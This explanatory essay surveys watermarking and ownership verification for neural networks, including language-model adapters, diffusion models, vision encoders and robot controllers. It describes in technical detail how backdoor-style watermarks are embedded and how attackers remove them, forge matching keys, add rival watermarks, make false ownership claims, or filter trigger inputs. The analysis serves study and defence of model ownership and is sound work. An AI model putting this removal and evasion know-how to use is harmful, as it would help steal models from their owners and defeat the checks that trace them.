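The owner keeps the original $A$ and $B$ and uses their pseudo-inverses, written $A^\dagger$ and $B^\dagger$, to undo the multiplication. If an attacker's retraining has added a change $\Delta$ to the published correction, the owner recovers

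$$B^\dagger(B'A' + \Delta)A^\dagger = C + B^\dagger \Delta A^\dagger.$$

The first term is the watermark and the second is damage. The test then checks whether the 163,840 numbers recovered across the whole model resemble $C$ more than an unrelated matrix would. Oh and colleagues require a p-value below 0.0005.

They trained adapters for three epochs on either commonsense questions or Alpaca, a set of general instructions, then continued with ordinary LoRA training for one more epoch on the same task or the other one. They measured commonsense performance by percentage accuracy and used GPT-4 to score instruction-following from 1 to 10.

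| First three epochs | Extra epoch | p-value | Score on the extra epoch's task | Score after three epochs on that task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Commonsense | $3.86 \times 10^{-3111}$ | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Instructions | Commonsense | $1.71 \times 10^{-1171}$ | 60.2% | 83.1% |
| Commonsense | Instructions | $2.81 \times 10^{-178}$ | 3.56 | 5.81 |
| Instructions | Instructions | $9.08 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.78 | 5.81 |

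All four watermarks pass, but the p-values overstate how well they survived. With so many numbers to compare, even a faint resemblance produces an extremely small p-value. If the p-values come from a standard correlation test, the smallest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the recovered matrix and the original, and the largest to about 0.01. Retraining had nearly erased the watermark in the last row.

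That last result is strong evidence against a single adapter the owner already suspected, but weaker evidence against one found by scanning many. Scanning 100,000 public adapters with the 0.0005 threshold would produce about 50 false alarms, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them would miss this watermark.

The test was also short, at one extra epoch. In three of the four cases, that epoch left the adapter much worse at the task than ordinary training would have, so a thief would probably keep training. The exception was the commonsense adapter trained further on commonsense questions, which still performed well and kept the strongest watermark. The last row is odd because the attacker reused the owner's task and data, which is usually the least damaging kind of attack, yet did the most damage. The drop from 5.81 to 3.78 suggests that the extra epoch changed this adapter greatly.

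### Image generators

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, teach the model a second, secret version of this task. The owner blends each noisy watermark picture $x_t$ with a fixed trigger picture $b$,

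$$\tilde{x}_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.2\,b,$$

and trains the model to remove the noise from the blend. In the simplest version, the watermark is a single picture of an apple. Anyone who generates images in the normal way never adds $b$, so the apple does not appear. The owner, who needs access to the model's internal steps, adds $b$ at each one and gets the apple back.

Peng and colleagues embedded the watermark in a CIFAR-10 generator with 20,000 updates in batches of 128. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the recovered apple images scored 0.997, against 0.029 for the output of an unmarked model. They then attacked the watermark by fine-tuning all layers on images from the owner's training set. The watermark failed verification once the attack had used 20% as much data as the embedding. If that amount counts every image in every batch, the attack needed only about 4,000 updates. They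 attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting and conclude that the watermark withstands only fine-tuning with small amounts of data.

This is a poor result for the watermark, because reusing the owner's images usually makes an attack milder. However, the verification rule was demanding. It compares the recovered pictures with noisy copies of the apple at a significance level of 0.01, so it tests whether the watermark is nearly intact. When Peng and colleagues averaged only the pictures with a similarity above 0.8, the watermark still passed after the attacker had used 50% as much data. Discarding the other pictures can be justified because an unmarked model would hardly ever draw a recognisable apple. Counting the pictures above 0.8 and comparing that count with the count for unmarked models would have shown more clearly that some of the watermark survived.

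Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, tested a wider range of adaptation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model. Their watermark needs no secret prompt. The owner trains the generator so that its images for "a photo of a cat" still look like cats to people but score slightly higher as dogs on a private classifier, with a target of 55% dog and 45% cat. The classifier is a frozen copy of the original diffusion model, which scores how well a picture fits a prompt by how accurately it removes noise from the picture when given that prompt.

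The verifier gets a copy of the suspect's weights and compares its pictures with those of an unmarked generator. As in the smoothing guarantee for classifiers, the verifier can also add random noise to the weights and combine the results over many noisy copies. Qi and colleagues do not give every layer the same noise. They first fine-tune the model briefly and measure how far each layer moves compared with the average layer:

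$$\text{LFS}(l) = \frac{\bar\delta_l}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\bar\delta_j}.$$

Here $\bar\delta_l$ is the typical change per weight in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Layers that change more get proportionally more noise, both while the owner embeds the watermark and during verification. This works because fine-tuning on different kinds of images changes the layers in a similar pattern. In a trial on six image collections, from faces to landscapes, the layers ranked in broadly the same order by amount of change. The owner can therefore prepare for ordinary fine-tuning without knowing what a user will train on.

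The method was compared with two older ones. WatermarkDM makes the model draw a fixed picture in response to a secret prompt, and SleeperMark hides a string of bits in the pictures the model draws in response to such a prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which the verifier detected the watermark, with the detection threshold set at one false positive per million images. It shows the lowest result across four image collections for full fine-tuning and across four ranks for LoRA.

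| Adaptation | Steps | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, no noise | Cert-LAS, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights | 2,000 | 0 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| LoRA, ranks 20 to 640 | 2,000 | 0 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Custom Diffusion | 500 | 0 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |

DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion teach a generator one particular subject, in these tests a dog and a plush tortoise. The attacks were strong enough to remove WatermarkDM's watermark. In short runs, the LoRA rank affected how often the watermark was still detected. After 200 steps, the detection rate was 68.7% at rank 20 and 45.1% at rank 640, and by 2,000 steps it was zero at every rank. The results for SleeperMark and Cert-LAS are too close for these tests to distinguish between them.

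### Vision encoders and robot controllers

A vision encoder turns a picture into a list of features that other software can use for many tasks. Chistyakova and Pautov watermark two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, with a 32-bit message in each of 1,000 secret images. An image counts as detected if the decoder gets at most five bits wrong on average over several noisy versions of it. They fine-tune all layers for ten epochs, either to sort 18,175 product photographs into nine classes or to outline the foods in 7,118 pictures.

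With DINOv2, the owner detected the watermark in 87% of the secret images after the sorting task and 75% after the outlining task. The outlining task lowered detection more with less than half as many pictures, so the amount of data is a poor measure of an attack's strength when the tasks differ. In a separate test with CLIP, the detection rate was 97% after five epochs of outlining. For a watermark based on the older smoothing method, with the same noise in every layer, the rate had fallen to zero after three epochs.

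Chistyakova and Pautov propose two limits, 750 and 600 detections out of 1,000. They calculate that a marked model has about a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the first, and an unmarked model about a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the second. The outlining result of 75% lies right on the first limit, which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-a-million chance of falling below it. The watermark was less at risk than this result suggests. If each bit independently had a 50% chance of matching, an unmarked model would get five or fewer bits wrong in only about one image in 17,700. Other encoders scored zero, so an owner could probably set the threshold far below 600.

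Robot controllers add a safety problem, since a trigger that changes the robot's behaviour could cause an accident. GuardVLA, the method in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoids this by keeping the check separate from normal operation. The models take a camera image and an instruction and return seven numbers that specify how a robot's gripper should shift, turn and open or close. The owner trains the model on camera images that contain a faint, hidden six-bit message. To verify ownership, the owner replaces two parts of the model. A new projector passes the image features to the language model in a way that brings out the watermark, and a classifier replaces the part that controls the arm.

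The owner first checks that the robot still completes enough of its tasks, a condition that many classifier tests leave out, and treats a model that fails as broken rather than unmarked. The owner then checks the watermark score, which is the classifier's average confidence that the model is marked, over 50 trials per task with ten readings each. Both checks use thresholds set in advance.

The experiments in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* use LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of simulated tasks. An owner can mark a model on one suite, and an attacker can adapt it to another, much like the move from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. The paper reports that the watermark remains detectable after adaptation. The swapped parts are a possible weak point, because the owner trains them to read the original model's features, and adaptation can change those features.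 The best control would be an unmarked model adapted to the same new suite, because the classifier learned to recognize unmarked models from examples trained on the old suite.

### Deliberate removal

In all of these tests, the attacker was only trying to make the model good at a task. Qi and colleagues also attacked the watermark directly, by searching for the most damaging change to the weights within a limit on the change's total length. The table gives the detection rates in per cent.

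| Length of the change | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, no noise | Cert-LAS, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 86.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 98.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.5 |

Without noise, Cert-LAS survived every kind of ordinary adaptation with a detection rate of at least 98.7%, but the smallest deliberate change removed it completely. WatermarkDM, which ordinary fine-tuning had removed, withstood that change better than Cert-LAS did. Watermarks can therefore rank in one order for surviving adaptation and in the reverse order for surviving a targeted attack.

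As with classifiers, both the size and direction of the change matter. SleeperMark's detection rate fell noticeably only when a random change to the weights reached a size of 0.009, but a change of 0.0003 in the worst direction was enough. Cert-LAS without noise is probably so fragile because its test counts whether the classifier leans towards "dog", however slightly, and a small change can reverse a slight lean.

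The attack on SleeperMark used the owner's decoder, and the attack on Cert-LAS used the private classifier, neither of which a real thief would have. The failures therefore do not show that an attack without this access would succeed, and the survival of Cert-LAS with noise is more impressive because the attacker had it. However, its detection rate of 96.5% comes from a test on individual images. The stricter procedure behind the mathematical guarantee confirmed ownership in only about 67% of attempts after the strongest attack. The guarantee covers a change with a total length of about 1.5 times the noise level, or roughly 0.015 when the noise averages 0.01 per weight. Even the smallest attack was much larger than this, if its length is measured in the same way.

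The language-model experiments also included attacks without retraining. Li and colleagues stored the weights at 8-bit precision and pruned 20% of them, and the secret rules still worked perfectly. Oh and colleagues had to set 99.9% of an adapter's weights to zero before the watermark disappeared, which ruined the adapter. Both results are useful to an owner whose customers compress their models, but neither attack uses knowledge of how the watermark works. Oh and colleagues also tried an attack designed to disrupt the reading of a watermark. It rebuilds the adapter at a lower rank while changing its function as little as possible. They could still detect the watermark after cutting one adapter's rank from 32 to as low as 1.

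A thief who knew the Double-I method but not the key could fine-tune the model to correctly answer many kinds of yes-or-no questions with random letters in front of them. The reference set might weaken this attack because it has already taught the model that other prefixes don't change the answer, so the thief may have to guess both the right prefix and the right kind of question. This would be easy to test by mixing such questions into the same 22,960 finance examples and comparing the result with a model trained on the finance examples alone for the same number of updates.

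## What a surviving watermark proves about ownership

In a dispute, the owner reads the watermark from a suspect network and argues that the network is a stolen copy. The argument depends on five claims:

1. The score is too high to be an accident.
2. The owner did not construct the key to fit the suspect network.
3. The suspect network descends from the one the owner marked.
4. Nobody else has an equal or better claim to that network.
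5. The suspect had no permission to use it.

A well-chosen threshold supports the first claim, as long as the owner chose the key honestly. Retraining tests indicate whether the owner is likely to have a signal to read. They provide no evidence for the other four claims, which a thief can contest without removing the watermark.

### What a watermark has to guarantee

Adi and colleagues turned some of these concerns into formal requirements. In their framework, the owner generates a secret marking key and a public verification key, then embeds the marking key in the network. The watermark must leave the network's accuracy unchanged and withstand three kinds of attacker:

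| Requirement | What the attacker has | What the attacker must not be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Unremovability | The marked network and the public key | An equally accurate network without the watermark |
| Unforgeability | The marked network and the public key | A secret key that matches the owner's public key and passes verification |
| Non-trivial ownership | Only the watermarking algorithm | A key pair, fixed in advance, that passes verification on a network the attacker has never seen |

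A scheme meets a requirement if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of success. A retraining test checks only unremovability, and only against the attacks tried. Even if the watermark survives, another attacker might remove it by using a higher learning rate or knowing more about the method. Repeated survival therefore can't prove that a scheme meets the requirement, though a single removal that takes little computing power is enough to show that it doesn't.

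Adi and colleagues prove that a trigger set can meet all three requirements, but their proof of unremovability assumes that the backdoor is "strong". Roughly, this means that anyone able to remove it could train an accurate network from any starting point in the same time, and so wouldn't need to steal one. Whether a real trigger set has this property has to be tested, and fast removal attacks such as REFIT suggest that the usual ones do not. If so, the theorem does not apply to them.

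Unforgeability prevents a thief from passing off a fake secret key as the match for the owner's public key, but it doesn't stop the thief from publishing a different public key and embedding a watermark that matches it. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy and leave it out of their proof. The owner would want the thief's watermark to be easy to remove, but this conflicts with unremovability, since a method that makes every watermark hard to remove also protects the thief's.

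### How much may the network change?

Adi and colleagues ask how far someone can change a network before it stops being the owner's. They leave a theoretical answer to future work and rely on their verification rule, which accepts a network only if it is still accurate on the ordinary task and still labels almost all of the trigger set as the owner trained it to. The networks they adapted to new tasks fail this rule, although the surviving triggers leave no real doubt about where those networks came from.

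The rule combines two questions: whether the network descends from the owner's, and how much of it still belongs to the owner. A watermark can help answer only the first. If a thief froze the marked layer and retrained all the others, every bit of the watermark would survive. A copy trained on the stolen network's answers has none of the original weights but may still inherit the trigger responses. If Kimi K2.5 had carried a watermark, a perfect score would have identified it as the base of Composer 2, but would not have shown whether Kimi K2.5's training made up a quarter of the total or nine-tenths.

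### A second watermark in the same network

A thief who cannot remove the owner's watermark can add another and claim to be the owner. In a preliminary experiment, Uchida and colleagues embedded a second 256-bit watermark in the layer that held the first. The damage to the first watermark depended on the size of the layer.

| Averaged weights in the layer | Owner's bits read wrongly | Owner's bits still correct |
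|---|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% | 177 |
| 1,152 | 8.6% | 234 |
| 2,304 | 0.4% | 255 |

In the smallest layer, the two watermarks together must fit 512 bits into 576 averaged weights, which probably explains why they interfere so much. All three scores still exceed the 167 correct bits needed for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A score of 255 correct bits is excellent for an owner who fears removal, but in an ownership dispute it could mean that two people each hold a working key.

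*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* tested NeuralMark against an attacker who added a second watermark at 1,000 times the owner's embedding strength during 100 epochs of retraining on a new dataset. The owner could still read every NeuralMark bit, while only 53.9% of the bits embedded with the 2017 method were read correctly, which is close to chance. But the attacker's watermark was also fully readable, so NeuralMark did not prevent the attacker from adding a second watermark to the model.

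A judge cannot reliably tell which of two watermarks was added first by retraining the network and seeing which one weakens first, because tests of this method have given opposite results. In Adi and colleagues' test with two trigger sets, further retraining damaged the rival's later set and spared the owner's. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* and found the reverse. They trained both sets for the same number of epochs and then fine-tuned the networks for ten more. On networks for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the rival's set then scored about 82% on average, compared with 57% for the owner's.

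Both scores are far above chance, but with a threshold between them, the thief's watermark would pass and the owner's would fail. Li and colleagues used different networks, and their CIFAR-10 classifier was about 85% accurate, compared with 94% in the original experiment. These differences may partly explain the disagreement, but a judge cannot use durability to decide which watermark came first when the results are so contradictory.

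### A key constructed afterwards

A thief can also leave the network alone and construct a key to fit it. This is very easy for the watermark of Uchida and colleagues because each bit is the sign of a sum. If a random row of the key gives the wrong bit, the thief can reverse the sign of every number in that row. In the earlier example with weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the row −1, 0.5 and −0.5 gives −0.45, so the bit is 0. The reversed row 1, −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.45, so the bit is 1. Checking all 256 rows and reversing the wrong ones produces a perfect score on any network, whether or not it was watermarked.

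*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* describes a more laborious version, in which the attacker chooses a false message, freezes the network and trains the key until it yields that message. This also scored 100% on the 2017 method. A thief can do something similar with triggers. Lee and colleagues describe adjusting pictures of apples, almost imperceptibly, until the stolen network labels each one "airplane". The adjusted pictures then look like a trigger set that the thief embedded.

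NeuralMark counters this because its watermark is a hash of the secret matrix. If a forger reverses one row to correct a bit, the hash changes and the forger has 256 new bits to match. In tests on two datasets, forged watermarks matched about 49% of the bits. This is reassuring but expected, because the test used ten random forgeries, and random bits match half of the time.

A forger with a computer can try far more than ten keys. At the threshold of 167 bits, the forger would find one that passes after trying between one and two million random keys, on average. A false-positive rate of one in a million is therefore strict for an honest owner with one key but weak against someone who searches for a key. This is a good reason for NeuralMark's stricter threshold of 227 bits, since no feasible search would find a key that reaches it. However, the stricter threshold lets the owner tolerate only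 29 wrong bits after retraining, instead of 89.

Even with hashing, a thief can choose a key honestly and embed a matching watermark in the stolen network, and hashing does not show who chose a key first.

### Publishing a commitment to the key

Adi and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment to show that the key is older than the dispute. The owner combines each trigger image and its label with random numbers and publishes the resulting strings. The strings reveal nothing about the triggers, but the owner cannot later claim that they were made from different triggers. Publishing them on a time-stamped public record, such as a blockchain, proves that the trigger set existed by the recorded date.

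A published commitment is a good defence against keys constructed afterwards, because the forger needs the finished network to construct one. It also helps against a second watermark if the owner published it before anyone could steal the network. An owner who waits until a dispute begins loses that advantage. Li and colleagues make this objection to DAWN, which awards a network with two watermarks to whoever registered first, so a thief can win by registering before a careless owner does.

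Verifying ownership also puts the watermark at risk, because the owner has to reveal the triggers. Anyone who learns them can remove the watermark by retraining the network to give different answers to them. Adi and colleagues consider this risk acceptable when a trustworthy judge keeps the triggers secret. For public checks, the owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal one at a time, but embedding too many reduces the network's accuracy.

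Their other solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a verifier that the network returns the committed labels without revealing the triggers used in the proof. The verifier must also be sure that those labels are wrong, since any good network returns correct ones. The owner therefore commits to more triggers than necessary and reveals a randomly chosen half or so. Each correctly labelled image has about a 50% chance of being revealed, so an owner who had included many would almost certainly be caught. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of the full proof as an open problem.

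### False claims prepared in advance

A time stamp shows when a key existed, but not that it was made honestly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, study an accuser who prepares a trigger set of adversarial examples before the victim trains a network. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes that mislead a classifier. They often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools others trained for the same task. An accuser who publishes a commitment to such images can later claim ownership of almost any network trained for that task.

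To make a false claim, the accuser needs only data similar to the victim's and does not need to know the victim's weights or training settings. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 methods for proving ownership and found that all are vulnerable to false claims, because each one checks a network's answers to inputs that the accuser supplies. They attacked several well-known methods, including that of Adi and colleagues, and made successful false claims against networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and against Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. Their analysis does not cover watermarks read directly from the weights.

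These attacks defeat non-trivial ownership. Adi and colleagues proved this property by assuming that a network labels meaningless images at random and misclassifies meaningful ones no more often than its average error rate. The accuser violates the second assumption by searching for images that networks misclassify. The binomial threshold has the same limitation, because it assumes that the owner drew the labels at random.

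A higher threshold makes false claims harder. Liu and colleagues consider setting it at the lowest score among known stolen copies, but a thief could then escape by weakening the watermark slightly. Setting it at the highest score among independent networks catches more thieves but also more innocent developers. The choice matters particularly after retraining. An owner whose trigger-set matches have fallen from 100 to 30 can still pass a threshold of 28, but those 30 matches are good evidence only if the owner chose the key honestly.

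A judge could require labels that the claimant did not choose. For example, developers could publish a commitment to their trigger images, wait for a public random number to be announced, and derive the labels from it before embedding the watermark. An adversarial image would still push other networks towards a particular label, but that label would match the assigned one only by chance. A dishonest developer could register many sets of images and keep the one with the most matches, so the public record would have to limit or count registrations.

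False ownership claims can also succeed against fingerprinting in the older sense, which embeds nothing in the model. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three such methods, using one of the simplest techniques for making adversarial examples.

### Watermarks that resist a second embedding

Li and colleagues try to prevent piracy by tying the watermark to the network's ordinary accuracy. They choose a small block of the image, usually six by six pixels, and a secret black-and-white pattern for it. Normal pixels lie between 0 and 1, but the pattern uses values around 2,000 for white and −2,000 for black. During the original training, the network learns to ignore the block when it contains this pattern. They call this a null embedding. The network also learns to return one fixed label when black and white are swapped, which gives the owner a clear response to check.

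Learning to ignore one extreme pattern seems to constrain the whole network. When Li and colleagues tried to add a second null embedding to a watermarked MNIST network, its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level, within a few batches. Even with all the training data, recovering took about ten times as much training as building a new network with the thief's own watermark. With 1% of the data, the network had recovered only about half of its accuracy after a million batches. Under those conditions, a thief would do better to train a new network.

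The design also links the watermark to a person. The owner uses a private cryptographic key to sign a text containing a name and time stamp. Hash functions then turn the signature into the pattern, its position and the fixed label. An authority can check the signature and derive the same watermark from it. A thief who discovers the pattern still cannot produce the owner's signature.

This is the strongest technical answer to a second watermark of the same kind, but it has practical limits. The owner has to embed it during the original training, so it cannot protect a network that has already been trained. An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel value of 2,000, so the owner may be unable to check the watermark through a website that accepts only uploaded pictures. A thief could also embed a different kind of watermark, such as a set of abstract images, and the authority would then have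 to refuse all other kinds or rely on dates.

### Asking both sides for an unmarked original

Lee and colleagues propose a simpler way to settle the dispute, in which the judge asks both parties for a working, unwatermarked version of the network. The owner has one from before embedding the watermark, while the thief has only the marked copy. Courts and researchers can use the same test for images, because someone who adds a watermark to another person's marked picture does not have the clean original.

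The proposal depends on the owner having an unmarked original. Uchida and colleagues embed their watermark while training the network, and Adi and colleagues found that trigger sets lasted best when the trigger sets were included in training from the start. In both cases, no unmarked version ever existed. The owner could train one, but that would take a second full training run and produce a different network. It would show the judge only that the owner can train a good network for the task.

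*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* has a version that avoids this difficulty. The owner and the thief must each submit a copy of the network that contains only their own watermark. A thief who has added a watermark to the stolen network cannot do this, because every copy the thief has still contains the owner's. This test works well against a second embedding but not against a key constructed afterwards. If the thief constructed the key to fit the stolen weights, it also fits the owner's identical copy, so the owner cannot produce a version without the thief's "watermark" either. Adjusted trigger images may likewise fool the owner's unmarked original, because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

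The judge would also need to check that each submitted network is related to the disputed one. Otherwise a thief could submit any public network of similar accuracy. Comparing the weights might reveal such a relationship, and the comparison would itself be useful evidence that one network was derived from the other.

Both versions fail if the thief has removed the owner's watermark, because an earlier time stamp is of little use once the watermark no longer passes verification. Lee and colleagues argue that such a thief would use the cleaned network and avoid a dispute, but they also consider one who wants to claim ownership. In their experiment, the thief trained a new network on the stolen network's outputs and embedded a new trigger set in it. The thief's set clearly led the owner's in 24 of 55 cases, and in 21 of those the lead was at least 60 percentage points. When the thief instead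 constructed a false trigger set for the new network, it led by at least 20 points in 23 cases.

The replies therefore work best together. An early commitment exposes later forgeries, a hash prevents the owner from tailoring the key, and comparing the two parties' networks can reveal who added a second watermark. All of them require the owner's watermark to still be readable.

### When the watermark is missing or unreadable

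If the owner finds no watermark, the suspect network may still be a copy. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can remove a trigger-set watermark without making the network less useful, and retraining on the owner's images sometimes brings a faded watermark back. The more often the watermark survives the kinds of retraining a thief might have used, the more a score below the threshold counts in the suspect's favour.

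The owner may also be unable to detect a watermark that is still in the network. A thief who offers the network through a website controls how each customer's picture is processed and what answer is returned. Lee and colleagues trained a filter for each class to reproduce ordinary images. The filters reproduce unusual images badly, so the thief can spot likely triggers and return random labels for them. The filters distinguished triggers from ordinary images with at least 85% accuracy for 38 of the 55 networks. They worked least well for triggers that resembled the ordinary images.

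The thief can stop the triggers from working without detecting them. *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a service can slightly distort every incoming picture so that the network still recognises ordinary images but no longer responds to the triggers. The attack also uses brief fine-tuning to preserve accuracy. The owner can prepare by embedding distorted versions of the triggers as well.

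A retraining test that feeds the triggers directly into the network would not reveal either problem. An owner with access to the weights could bypass the service in the same way, but Lee and colleagues note that a thief is unlikely to hand over the weights unless a lawsuit forces them to.

### Evidence from memorised training images

An owner can also look for traces that ordinary training leaves in a model. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which are slightly better at removing noise from images in their training set. The owner trains the model on a set of images, keeps secret which images they are, and later checks whether the suspect model removes noise from them unusually well. Image quality does not suffer because the owner embeds nothing.

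For each secret image, the verifier adds noise at 50 random levels, has the generator reconstruct the image in one step each time, and measures the error. The score is the 25th percentile of the 50 errors. To judge whether a score is unusually low, the verifier uses small networks trained on similar images that the generator has never seen. For each image, they predict a limit that the score should fall below only once in 1,000 times if the generator has never seen the image.

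The suspect generator has to beat the limit on enough secret images to bring the p-value below $10^{-6}$. With 5,000 secret images, chance alone would produce about five such hits, and 20 are enough to pass. The owner's CIFAR-10 generator beat the limit on 75.3% of its training images, a rate that would give nearly 3,800 hits. A second test requires the owner's generator to reconstruct the secret images much better than public generators do, which guards against an owner who picks images that any generator can reconstruct easily.

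Fine-tuning hardly affected this evidence. After 500 updates, the recognition rate was 75.4%. The signal also persisted when an attacker added noise to the weights or trained low-rank adapters on Stable Diffusion for 2,000 steps. These attacks were short compared with the 2018 attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which took about 30,000 updates. In a longer run, the model's memory of particular images could fade, just as its memory of a trigger set can.

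The test did no better than chance on a copy trained from scratch on 50,000 of the stolen generator's pictures, since the copy's training data did not include the secret images. Jiang and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their threat model, but it is another case in which a negative result does not indicate independent origin. Some trigger sets carry over to copies trained on a stolen model's outputs, at least in classifiers, so a watermark can identify a copy that a test based on memorised images would miss.

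The false-positive rate depends on the predicted limits being accurate. If an unrelated generator beat them 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, it would score about 50 hits and pass easily. The copy trained from scratch is a useful control because it stayed at the expected rate. Running the first test on many independently trained generators would be a better control. The public generators appear only in the second test, which compares them with the owner's.

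Even a correct positive result shows only that the suspect generator, or one it descends from, was trained on the secret images. If two companies had bought the same photographs, each could find its "secret" images in the other's generator. The owner therefore has to show that nobody else had the images. A time-stamped commitment to the set would help prove that the owner did not choose it afterwards. The verifier also needs the weights of both generators, so this method cannot be used against a thief who offers access only through a website.

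### What a judge would still have to decide

The idealised judge in these papers keeps keys secret, understands the statistics and can demand weights from both sides. Liu and colleagues also expect the judge to fix one threshold before receiving any claims, which means training networks and trigger sets to calibrate it. A real court would probably rely on expert witnesses for much of this, and the opposing side could challenge the choice of key, the threshold and the unmarked models used for comparison.

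A court would also have to decide whether the person who embedded the watermark owns the network. Uchida and colleagues foresee that a platform might embed watermarks on behalf of copyright holders, in which case the key holder is not the owner. If copyright turns out not to protect weights, the owner might have to rely on a contract or trade-secret law.

A surviving watermark does not show whether the owner permitted the use. If Composer 2 had inherited a watermark from its base model, the watermark would have correctly identified that model, but Moonshot had authorised the use. Uchida and colleagues suggest giving each recipient a copy with a different watermark. The owner could then trace a leaked network to one customer and would know which licence to produce in court.
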